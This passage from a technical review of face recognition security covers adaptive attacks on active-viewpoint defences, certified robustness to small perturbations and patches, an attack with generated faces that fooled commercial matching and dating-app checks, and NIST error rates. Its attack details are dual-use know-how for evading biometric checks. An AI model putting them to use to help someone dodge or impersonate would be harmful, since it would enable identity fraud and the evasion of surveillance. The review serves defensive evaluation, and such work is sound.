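The adaptive attackers knew the models' parameters and tried four approaches. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Aim of the attack | EAD, dodging | EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation |
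|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, averaged over random camera movements | 22.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Corrupt the stored information | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Make the camera stay still | 16.8 | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong decision, using the policy's actual movements | 15.8 | 7.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

A determined attacker could probably do better than these attacks. The last attack follows the system's real behaviour, yet it did worse against EAD than the first, which assumes random movements. Wu and colleagues suspect that the gradients became too small or too large to be useful after passing through so many steps. If so, the poorer result comes from a flaw in the attack and isn't evidence that EAD is robust.

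The problem is worse for REIN-EAD, because an attack through all 16 steps needed too much memory for Yang and colleagues to run. The strongest adaptive attack in the table succeeded in 8.2% of dodging attempts, while ordinary 3DAdv glasses succeeded in 13.5%. This suggests the adaptive attack was too weak, so the fall from 22.1% to 8.2% is poor evidence that the newer system is harder to fool.

The attack meant to keep the camera still may also contain a mistake. Both groups print a formula that rewards large movements instead of small ones. This could be a misprint, but if their code does the same, they didn't test the attack they describe.

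### An accessory designed for every angle

The obvious way to counter EAD is to compute glasses that work from every angle the camera can reach. The experiments partly test this. 3DAdv computes its pattern over views within 15 degrees of straight on, and the adaptive attack with random movements covers the camera's whole range.

But the attacker could change only the pattern on a flat patch of fixed shape and position. Real accessories can have depth. A ridged frame, for example, could show one pattern from the left and another from the right. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes attacks using a three-dimensional surface and reports 50 physical tests, more than were done for any of the seven earlier attacks it lists. Wu's and Yang's groups both cite this paper, but neither tested its own face system against the attack.

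Yang and colleagues tested the system on everyday objects, letting the camera turn up to 90 degrees to either side and putting the patch on the object's curved surface. Ordinary attacks succeeded at most 4.3% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 29.0% of the time. The system was still better than the single-photograph defences, though far from secure. Objects differ from faces in many ways, so this result only suggests that the adaptive results for faces may be too favourable.

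### Where the method fits

A border gate is probably the best place for EAD, because it could have a moving camera and travellers already expect to stand still for a few seconds. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem, since Yang and colleagues report 11.5 milliseconds per recognition step, or about 0.2 seconds for 16 views. Moving the camera would take longer. A gate with several fixed cameras could take all the photographs at once, but then the system couldn't choose its views.

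A phone can't move its own camera, so the user would have to turn their head. This would give an attacker control over the views, which they did not have in the simulation. An impersonator could turn less than requested, or pause at the angles where the glasses work best. The phone would need to measure the head's angle and continue only once the user reached the requested one.

EAD can't help when the system has only one photograph, such as a picture attached to an online application. Asking for several uploads wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could edit each picture separately, whereas the experiments assume the same physical patch appears in every view.

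Surveillance video often shows a face from several angles as someone walks past, but the operator can't choose the angles, so the results for random views are a better guide than those for full EAD. But those results cover only impersonation. People trying to avoid surveillance would use dodging, which was more successful than impersonation in most of the adaptive tests.

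## Can robustness to small perturbations be proved for face verification?

Face verification can be proved robust, but only to changes far smaller than a pair of glasses. The proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no change within a stated limit will alter the decision on a given photograph, however much computing power the attacker has. This rules out better attacks within that limit, which tests of the defences described so far can't do.

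### What a certificate guarantees

A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and proofs that cover only tiny changes don't rule out a network being easy to fool. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed to be certifiable, adds that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a system wrongly accepts a stranger, a certificate for that photograph guarantees only that the system will still accept the stranger after small changes to the image. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the decision is both correct and certified for changes up to a chosen size.

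A certificate can be useful even though the operator never sees the photograph as it was before the attack. A certificate of size e for the received image guarantees the same decision for every image within e of it. If the attacker's change was smaller than e, the original is one of those images, so the attack didn't change the decision. However, the operator can't tell whether the change was smaller than e.

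### From class scores to angles

Most certificates are for classifiers, which compute a score for every class and choose the highest. Suppose the scores can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the image:

$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|\le L\,\|\eta\|$$

Here F(x) is the list of scores for image x, η is the perturbation, and L is the Lipschitz constant. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If F₁ is the highest score and F₂ the second highest, the decision can't change for any perturbation smaller than

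$$\frac{F_1(x)-F_2(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

The smallest change that closes a gap between two scores lowers the higher one and raises the lower one by half the gap each. This moves the list of scores by the gap divided by √2, and dividing that distance by L converts it into a change in the image.

Proofs based on class scores don't work for verifying new people, because new people have no class scores and the decision depends on the angle between two embeddings. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes its certificate as the first for open-set face recognition. It shows that a Lipschitz constant of 1, the condition often used for classifiers, is also enough for verification, though the proof has to deal with angles.

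### A certificate for a pair of faces

Let F(x) now be the feature, the network's output before the system scales it to length one. If F is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation can't move the feature further than it moves the image. The certificate follows in four steps:

1. After a perturbation of size e, the new feature lies somewhere in a ball of radius e around F(x).
2. Seen from the origin, the direction in that ball furthest from F(x) is the one that just touches its edge. This line, F(x) and a radius of the ball form a right-angled triangle, so the feature can turn by at most arcsin(e/‖F(x)‖), provided that e is smaller than ‖F(x)‖.
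3. The angle to the enrolled photograph can't change by more than the feature turns.
4. The decision is therefore safe as long as the feature turns by less than the gap between the pair's angle and the threshold.

With θ for the pair's angle and τ for the threshold angle, the decision can't change if

$$e<\|F(x)\|\,\sin|\theta-\tau|$$

This holds for gaps of up to 90 degrees and assumes that nobody has tampered with the enrolled photograph. The result agrees with Paik and colleagues' finding that the certified size is proportional to the length of the feature, because a short feature is easier to turn. A change of 0.1 turns a feature of length 2 by at most 2.9 degrees but can turn one of length 0.2 by 30 degrees, a difference that is lost when both are scaled to length one.

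The table shows worked examples for three pairs, using a threshold of 74 degrees and an illustrative feature length of 2. Colour values run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the certified change spread evenly over a 112 × 112 colour image and converted to the usual 255 levels.

| Pair | Angle | Gap | Certified size | Change to every colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, clear match | 50° | 24° | 0.81 | 1.07 levels |
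| Same person, near the threshold | 70° | 4° | 0.14 | 0.18 levels |
| Strangers | 90° | 16° | 0.55 | 0.72 levels |

The Carlini–Wagner attack in RobFR dodged the undefended ArcFace model on half the pairs with a root-mean-square change of a little under one level. A guarantee of 1.07 levels would therefore be useful, but it is well below the 2.38 levels the same attack needed against the model trained with TRADES. A better attack could need less than 2.38 levels, whereas a guarantee would hold against any attack within its limit.

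### Building a network that can't stretch its input

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. As Brau and colleagues explain, the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Common activation functions such as ReLU never stretch their input. Developers can therefore build a 1-Lipschitz network by restricting every layer to a constant of 1.

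Multiplying the layers' constants gives a much less useful bound for an ordinary trained network. If each of 50 layers could stretch its input by a factor of 1.2, the product would be about 9,100, and the certified size would shrink by the same factor for a feature of the same length. The network's true constant may be far lower, because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up, but it is hard to compute. Checking exactly whether any perturbation can change the decision is harder still. This problem is NP-complete for standard ReLU networks, which in practice rules out exact checks for large models.

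A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this because its designers know its Lipschitz constant in advance. The system computes the certificate from the feature's length and the angle between the pair's features, which it already gets from the single pass needed to recognise the face.

### Why ordinary face training gives tiny certificates

When Paik and colleagues applied a training method for typical face recognition systems, the certified perturbation sizes were very small. The formula suggests that short features are the reason. ArcFace and similar losses depend only on angles, so a short feature pointing in the right direction scores as well as a long one. Training therefore does nothing to keep features long, and a 1-Lipschitz network's limit on stretching prevents them from becoming long by accident.

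Multiplying every feature by ten afterwards wouldn't help, because the features would be ten times longer but the network would also be ten times more sensitive, and the two effects cancel. The network has to learn long features while staying within the Lipschitz limit.

Paik and colleagues propose a different training method that gives larger certified perturbation sizes, and demonstrate it with a proof-of-concept implementation. Any such method has to make the features longer, move pairs further from the threshold, or both. Long features alone aren't enough, because a model can have them and still be poor at telling people apart.

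They also derive an upper limit on the certified size for such a model. An example shows why a limit exists. Suppose two strangers' photographs typically differ by 0.25 in each colour value. A 112 × 112 colour image has 37,632 values, so the photographs are 0.25 × √37,632, or about 48.5, apart. Because the model is 1-Lipschitz, their features can't be further apart than that. If the features have equal length and are at right angles, the distance between them is √2 times their length, so neither can be longer than about 34. With features of that length, the certificate would be at most 14 for the pair at 50 degrees and 9.5 for the strangers.

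### How large is a pair of glasses?

At 6.5% of the image, the 2016 glasses frames would cover about 2,446 colour values in a 112 × 112 crop. If the pattern changes each of them by 0.5, the Euclidean size of the change is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{2446}\approx 24.7$$

That is about thirty times the 0.81 certified for the pair at 50 degrees. Changing all three colour values of a single pixel by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.87, so the certificate wouldn't cover even that change.

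Better training could narrow this gap but is unlikely to close it. To certify a change of 24.7 for the same pair, the feature would need a length of about 61. By the reasoning above, strangers' photographs would then have to differ by about 0.44 in a typical colour value, which is nearly half the range from black to white, and two aligned face crops are unlikely to differ that much.

Certifying robustness to glasses is difficult because the certificate measures a change by its Euclidean size, regardless of where in the picture it occurs. A guarantee for every perturbation of size 24.7 would cover the glasses, but it would also cover a shift of 32 levels in every colour value, in any pattern the attacker chose, which could redraw much of the face. An attacker who can only alter the glasses has far less freedom to change the picture.

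A change that the certificate doesn't cover may still fail to fool the model. The certificate therefore gives no evidence of how well a 1-Lipschitz face model resists glasses, if at all, and only a test with glasses computed to attack it would show that. Proofs for accessories need to limit the area that the attacker controls instead of the size of the change.

The certificate also covers only the image that enters the network. A perturbation or accessory that moves the detected landmarks shifts the alignment of the whole crop, and even a slight shift can change many pixels by more than the certificate allows.

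### Averaging many noisy copies

Developers who don't want to rebuild their network can get a Lipschitz limit by randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier described earlier takes a vote over noisy copies of a photograph, but an embedding has no classes to vote for. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings instead:

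$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,f(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\|x-x'\|$$

The limit holds for any network f whose embeddings have length one. Here ε is random noise added to every colour value, and σ is the noise's standard deviation. A small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't alter the average of their embeddings much. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but also hides more of the face.

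Combining this limit with the angle argument above gives a certified size for verification of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\|g(x)\|\,\sin|\theta-\tau|$$

The angle θ is now between g(x) and the stored vector. The average of unit vectors has length at most one, and it gets shorter as the noisy embeddings spread out. With σ = 0.25, already heavy noise at 64 levels, the certificate for a pair at 50 degrees is at most 0.13.

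Pautov and colleagues didn't test faces. They tested few-shot classification, where a model has to recognise classes it didn't see in training from one or five examples of each. This resembles open-set face recognition. The system averages the example embeddings into a prototype for each class and chooses the nearest prototype. If c₁ is the nearest and c₂ the second nearest, the distance from g(x) to the boundary between them is

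$$\gamma=\frac{\|c_2-g(x)\|^2-\|c_1-g(x)\|^2}{2\,\|c_2-c_1\|}$$

Dividing γ by the Lipschitz constant gives the certified size. The paper squares the denominator in both the theorem and the algorithm, which appears to be a mistake. If the code does the same, it overstates the certified size when the two prototypes are less than 1 apart and understates it when they are more than 1 apart.

### What the averaging costs

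Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so the system estimates it from a sample. This makes the guarantee probabilistic and the computation slow. Pautov and colleagues measured the time per image on a V100 graphics processor, using photographs of birds and a small network with a four-layer core.

| Noisy copies | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.51 seconds |
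| 100,000 | 4.74 seconds |

A face model with 50 or 100 layers would take much longer. An average estimated from noisy copies also contains leftover noise, which makes its distance from a prototype look larger than it is. Pautov and colleagues correct for this by computing two averages from separate sets of noisy copies and taking the dot product of their differences from the prototype. The leftover noise in the two sets is unrelated, so it cancels on average.

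If the system still couldn't determine which prototype was nearest after 500,000 copies, it gave no answer. This happened for 1.2% to 3.8% of test images, depending on the dataset and settings. At a border gate, travellers whose images got no answer would have to go to an officer. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most about 0.6% at the default confidence setting with five classes.

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) applies the same averaging to image search, which is closer to identification because the system looks for the nearest stored image. The paper's bound on the sampling error implies that, for 99.9% confidence, about 14,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate a 512-number embedding to within 0.05, and about 350,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

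They also prove a tighter limit on how far the averaged embedding can move. Their certified size is

$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{8}\right)$$

for embeddings of length one. Here d is the distance to the nearest stored image of anyone else minus the distance to the nearest stored image of the right person, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since d can't exceed 2, the certified size can't exceed about 1.35σ. Covering the glasses in the example would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of at least 18, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No face would be visible through it. The smoothed classifier that failed against computed glasses faced the same mismatch.

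### Generated faces and certified models

An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can also replace the whole face. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), from the same university group as the face certificate, describes how to generate a face that a recogniser matches to a chosen target, even though it looks like someone else. The generated face can appear to be a different gender from the target.

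The attacker collects the embeddings of many faces that share an attribute, such as being male, and finds the 100 main directions in which they vary. A second network, which turns embeddings back into pictures, generates a face for each direction. The attacker then uses the target system to score how similar the victim's photograph is to each of the 100 faces. The attacker combines these scores with earlier measurements of how similar the 100 faces are to one another to work out which mixture of the directions comes closest to the victim, and generates the corresponding face.

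This works because a mixture of 100 directions can get close to almost any embedding. In a space of d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between a random direction and the nearest mixture of k fixed directions is k/d. For k = 100 and d = 512, this gives a cosine of about 0.44, or an angle of about 64 degrees, well inside a threshold of 74 degrees.

With the more successful of two picture generators, Amazon's face comparison service returned a match at its default threshold in 86% to 94% of cases, depending on the photographs and the chosen gender. At the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it returned a match in 5% to 14% of cases. The researchers also used generated faces as profile pictures on the dating services Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, and passed the live face checks with their own faces.

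High success rates of this kind against a certified model wouldn't contradict its certificates. The certificate for the victim's photograph covers only images almost identical to it, and the generated face is a different picture. The attack works because many different-looking faces fall inside the threshold, which can also be true of a 1-Lipschitz model.

The system could even certify the false match. If the generated face is 64 degrees from the victim, which is 10 degrees inside the threshold, and its feature has a length of 2, the system can certify that no change smaller than 0.35 will reverse the mistaken acceptance.

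A stricter threshold is more useful here. An attacker needs about 40 directions in a 512-dimensional space to reach a cosine of 0.28 on average, but 128 to reach 0.5. Raising the threshold of an existing model would turn away too many honest users, so the researchers trained a prototype from scratch to work with a higher threshold. The attack's success rate fell by more than 80% with the same number of queries.

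## Can a face model be certified against patches and glasses?

A face model can in principle be certified against patches and glasses if the proof limits which pixels the attacker can change but allows any colours there. Researchers have published such certificates for image classifiers since about 2020. We know of no certified patch results for face models, either closed-set or open-set. In their work on face verification, Arvinte and colleagues mentioned certified patch methods only for classification, and noted that these methods reduce accuracy on clean images. We therefore present evidence from ordinary photographs and derive what face verification would need.

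Most of these certificates rely on masking part of the photograph. If a mask hides the whole patch, the masked photograph is the same as it would have been without the patch, so the attacker can't influence the model's output for it. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can try masks in enough positions that one of them must hide it. If the decision is the same under every mask, the patch can't have caused it.

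### Double masking step by step

The difficulty comes when the decisions differ, because the system then has to work out which of them to trust. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with a second round of masks. Their default uses 36 mask positions in a 6 × 6 grid:

1. Hide part of the photograph with each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify each masked copy.
2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
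3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority's. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks on top. If every answer still agrees with the dissenting one, return it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority's answer.

To certify a test photograph x with true label y, the tester checks that the classifier F is right under every pair of masks:

$$F(x\odot m_0\odot m_1)=y\quad\text{for all masks } m_0, m_1$$

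The symbol ⊙ means that the mask blanks out its part of the photograph. A pair of identical masks is equivalent to a single mask, so there are 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks to check, or 666 images in all.

Suppose a photograph passes all 666 checks and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one mask hides the patch completely and gives the right answer, so the 36 answers in step 2 can't all be the same wrong one. A wrong dissenting answer can't pass step 3 either, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes step 3, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right answer whichever second mask is added. The system therefore never reaches step 4 with a wrong majority.

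The masks have to be larger than the patch because they move in jumps. For a patch p pixels wide and a jump of s pixels, the mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. With a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph, using 36 mask positions requires masks of 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the image.

### Results on ordinary photographs

The table gives results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for a square patch covering 2% of the image at any position. All figures are percentages.

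| Defence | Undefended network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Not given | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 81.8 | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| PatchCleanser | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCensor (detection only) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 67.1 |

PatchCleanser loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy, a lower bound on accuracy under attack, falls from 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image to 46.1% at 8% and 20.5% at 25%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label.

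This defence takes extra time to run. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per photograph with 36 masks. Their fastest setting took 0.08 seconds but cut certified accuracy to 44.3%, because it used fewer masks, which have to be larger.

PatchGuard limits each feature in the network to a small region of the photograph, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The system then combines the features in a way that stops a few from determining the result. But a network limited to small regions classifies poorly, which explains the low clean accuracy. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines the two approaches by applying double masking to the features of such a network.

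*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that sees one narrow vertical strip of the photograph at a time. A photograph 224 pixels wide gives 224 overlapping strips, and the network casts one vote for a class on each strip. A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + b − 1 strips of width b. In the worst case, the patch moves all of those votes from the right class to its nearest rival, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2(m + b − 1) votes. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, the lead must exceed 100 votes.

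This would fail on glasses, which stretch across most of the face. Frames 160 pixels wide would touch up to 178 of the 224 strips, and the required lead would exceed the number of votes. Horizontal strips suit glasses better, but with frames 60 pixels high, at least 191 of the 224 would have to give the right answer, each from about a twelfth of the face. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines votes from rows, columns and square blocks, but this certified only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more small photographs than PatchGuard did.

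### Certified detection

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) gives a weaker guarantee. It uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small blocks, and makes it ignore different groups of blocks in turn. If every answer agrees with the original, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise it warns the user.

This needs only one mask at a time. An attacked photograph is accepted only if the model gives the same answer for every masked copy, including the one whose mask covers the patch. If the model is right about the clean photograph under that same mask, the attacker can cause a warning but not an undetected mistake.

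The table suggests that honest users would see many warnings. The network is right on 81.8% of clean photographs, but that includes 14.7 percentage points where the masked answers disagree. About 18% of its correct answers would therefore come with a false alarm.

### Carrying double masking over to pairs of faces

Verification has only two labels, match and non-match. Let x be the photograph from the camera, r the enrolled photograph, which nobody has tampered with, and t the threshold on the cosine. For a genuine pair, double masking is certain to return "match" if

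$$\min_{m_0,m_1}\cos(x\odot m_0\odot m_1,\;r)\ge t$$

For two different people, it is certain to return "non-match" if

$$\max_{m_0,m_1}\cos(x\odot m_0\odot m_1,\;r)<t$$

In all 666 masked versions, a genuine pair must therefore stay above the threshold and an impostor pair must stay below it. The proof is the same as before, and it also works for people who were not in the training data because it doesn't require a class for them.

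In the earlier examples, the genuine pair at 50 degrees had 24 degrees to spare and the strangers at 90 degrees had 16, so no two masks may widen the first angle or narrow the second by more than these margins. The strangers' angle could narrow too far if the model gives all heavily masked faces similar embeddings.

Double masking is likely to reduce clean accuracy more here than on ImageNet, because verification gives all unrecognisable faces the same answer, "non-match". Suppose an honest user matches under 35 masks, but the mask over the eyes takes the cosine below the threshold. The system then checks this dissenting answer by adding further masks on top of that one. Hiding more of the face will rarely restore the match, so all the answers will probably be "non-match" and the system will reject the user. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a badly masked photograph may get a different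 wrong answer each time, in which case the dissenting answer fails the check.

An operator worried only about impersonation can use a simpler defence. A phone could accept a face only if it matches under each of the 36 masks applied singly. An impersonator would then have to match under the mask that hides the patch, where the patch can't help. A stranger is certified if all 36 single-mask comparisons fall below the threshold, so the 630 pairs don't need to be checked. This is certified detection, except that the phone rejects the face instead of issuing a warning, and it gives no protection against dodging.

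A surveillance system could do the opposite and report a match if any single mask gives one. A dodger is then certain to be recognised if their face without the patch matches under all 36 masks. But each stranger has 36 chances of being falsely matched, and an impersonator succeeds easily.

### The mask that hides the glasses also hides the eyes

Whether honest users can pass these tests depends on how much of the face the masks hide. Suppose a pair of frames fits in a box 160 pixels wide and 60 pixels high on a 224 × 224 crop.

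A defender who prepares for square patches has to allow for one of 160 × 160 pixels. With 36 mask positions, each mask is 170 × 170 pixels and hides 58% of the image. Two masks in opposite corners hide 88%, leaving only the other two corners, which contain hardly any of the face, so no genuine pair could be certified this way.

Rectangular masks shaped like the box are 170 × 87 pixels, and each hides 29% of the image. But one mask can cover the eyes while another covers the nose and mouth, and the genuine pair must still match with both in place. The rule for phones uses only one mask at a time, so it is more realistic, though the user must still match with their eyes covered.

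A mask shaped like the frames would hide far less, about 6.5% of the image for the 2016 design, and leave the eyes visible through the lenses. It has to be thicker than the frames to allow for movement. If the rims are 10 pixels thick and can shift by 5 pixels in any direction, a single mask that covers every position needs rims 20 pixels thick, which shrinks each lens opening by 10 pixels in both width and height.

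Alignment puts glasses in nearly the same place in every crop. If one thickened mask covers every position the frames can take, the system can blank out that region in every photograph instead of using double masking. Nothing printed on the frames can then affect the decision.

In the RADAP experiments by Liu and colleagues, blanking exactly the glasses' pixels lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4% for a recogniser trained on faces with missing regions. If the system blanked those pixels in every photograph, 91.4% would in effect be a certified accuracy for that design of glasses in that position. But that figure comes from a closed set of 100 people, and the mask had no margin for movement. Open-set verification with a strict threshold would probably lose more accuracy.

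### What the defender has to know

The defender needs an upper limit on the accessory's size and a list of its possible shapes, but doesn't need to know its pattern or position. The proof doesn't cover an accessory that sticks out beyond every mask, so overestimating the size is safer than underestimating it. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch up to four times its real area, clean accuracy barely changed, though certified accuracy fell gradually.

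Certified accuracy also falls when the defence allows for more patch shapes. Xiang and colleagues used masks for six different rectangles to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

*On adversarial patches* (2019) describes attacks on an ArcFace model with a forehead patch as well as eyeglasses. A defender could use one fixed mask for each likely accessory, such as glasses, a forehead patch and a cloth face mask. These three accessories require only three single masks and three pairs, but one pair hides both the glasses frames and the whole lower face. A genuine user could be certified only if the model could still identify them from the rest of the face.

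Several separate stickers are harder still to certify against. For K patches, the tester has to check every combination of 2K masks. With a set of 36 masks, three stickers, one on the forehead and one on each cheek, would require checking nearly two million combinations of six. Even with just two patches of 1% each, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

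Like the certificates for small perturbations, this certificate doesn't apply if an accessory shifts the alignment of the face. The mask would also have to cover any shadows the glasses cast and reflections in the lenses.

### A 2023 attack on patch defences

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces DevoPatch, an attack that uses only the model's final decision. It pastes a large rectangle from another photograph over the original, then adjusts the corners to find the smallest rectangle that still fools the model. To impersonate someone, it uses a piece of that person's face.

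On faces, the attack succeeded on all 400 dodging pairs and all 400 impersonation pairs for each model and dataset, after about 1,000 queries on average. The table shows the average share of the image that the rectangle covered.

| Model | LFW, dodging | LFW, impersonation | CelebA, dodging | CelebA, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 11.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| CosFace | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
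| FaceNet | 6.6% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 7.2% |

These models had no defence. Chen and colleagues tested defences only on ImageNet, including two with certificates: derandomised smoothing, the voting method that Salman and colleagues built on, and a vision transformer called ECViT. The attack succeeded every time against both. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the rectangles covered 9.8% of the image on average for derandomised smoothing and 17.4% for ECViT. When the attacker wanted a particular answer, they covered 22.7% and 26.1% respectively.

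This doesn't contradict the certificates. The attack had no limit on area, so it could keep a rectangle large enough to replace most of the picture, which makes its 100% success rate not very informative. Chen and colleagues note that ECViT can't maintain its certification for rectangles larger than 10% of the image. They didn't test PatchCleanser.

The areas are more informative than the success rates, because a certificate for 2% patches would not have covered the average rectangle used against any of the face models. On LFW, the certificate would have had to cover patches of about 7% to 12%, and at those sizes PatchCleanser certifies fewer than half of ImageNet photographs.

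### Verifying an existing network

All the defences so far change how the system reaches its decision. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, instead try to prove that an existing network already resists patches. They divide the image into small groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by a Euclidean length of at most ε. Searching every choice of groups exactly is slow, so they replace the limit on the number of groups with a limit on the total change:

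$$\sum_g\|x^{(g)}-x^{*(g)}\|_2\le k\varepsilon$$

Here x* is the original image, x is the altered one, and (g) marks the pixels in group g. Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, so a proof for all images that satisfy it also covers those attacks. The method also approximates the network's calculations, again in a way that can miss a valid proof but can't produce a false one.

The networks are tiny, and the largest has three hidden layers of 100 units and classifies handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. When one group of four pixels was attacked, the method verified 69% of 100 test images for an adversarially trained version of this network, and 91% for a smaller one with two layers of 20 units. With ten groups, or about 5% of the image, it verified 80% for the smaller network. Each proof rules out only one chosen wrong answer.

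The attacker also could not choose the colours freely. In the 91% result, ε limited the change to a length of 0.1, whereas turning four pixels from black to white is a change of length 2. Nakagawa and colleagues say that their fixed grid may not fit the shapes of real patches, and leave larger images and modern architectures to future work. An ArcFace model takes 37,632 colour values as input, compared with 784 for these digits, and has far more units, so this method is far from able to verify a face model against glasses.

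## What do the defences cost in everyday recognition?

Nearly everyone who stands in front of a face recognition camera is honest, so a defence's effect on honest users matters a great deal to the operator. Papers on defences usually report this effect as accuracy on unattacked LFW pairs. That makes the effect look smaller than it would be at a bank or a border, where systems use much stricter thresholds.

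### What 3,000 pairs of strangers can't show

Half of LFW's 6,000 pairs show two different people. A system that accepts one stranger in a million would be expected to make 0.003 false matches on those 3,000 pairs. If a test finds no false matches, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Very low false match rates matter in practice, as Grother (2026) notes in *Face Recognition*. Apple, for example, claims a rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID.

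The threshold that gives the best accuracy on a research test can be far looser. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* lists such thresholds for an undefended ArcFace model, whose false match rate was 0.00% on LFW but 0.87% on AgeDB, or about one stranger in 115. Closed-set tests are even less informative. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested DOA on a model that only chooses between ten known people, so it has no false match rate.

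A rough calculation shows how a strict threshold magnifies small differences. Suppose the similarity scores of same-person pairs and of strangers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A model with accuracy a at its best threshold then has, at a false match rate of m, a false non-match rate of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-m)-2\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this to three of the models in RobFR.

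| Model | LFW accuracy | False non-matches at 1 in 1,000 | False non-matches at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ArcFace | 99.7% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.7% | 39% |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 64% | 98% |

These figures show how a loss of 0.3 percentage points on LFW could become a loss of 16 points at a strict threshold. They aren't predictions, because real scores don't follow normal distributions exactly, especially at the extremes.

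The area under the ROC curve, which Arvinte and colleagues used, has the same weakness because it averages over all thresholds. On the same assumptions, even their clean result of 0.978 would mean rejecting about 97% of honest users at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In their tests, random noise of up to 10 pixel levels lowered the area only to 0.965, but this doesn't show how a noisy camera would affect a system with a strict threshold.

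### Error rates in NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually evaluates face recognition algorithms on photographs that developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the October 2026 results for one algorithm from each of 451 developers, including Neurotechnology itself. The last two columns give the share of same-person pairs that the algorithms wrongly rejected.

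| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best algorithm | Median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
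| Border and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

How often a system rejects honest people depends heavily on the quality of the photographs. At kiosks, where no officer supervises the picture, people often tilt their heads down or stand partly out of the frame, and the median algorithm rejects about one honest person in eight. The rejection rate also depends on the algorithm. In March 2026, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs, about four times as many as the current best, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

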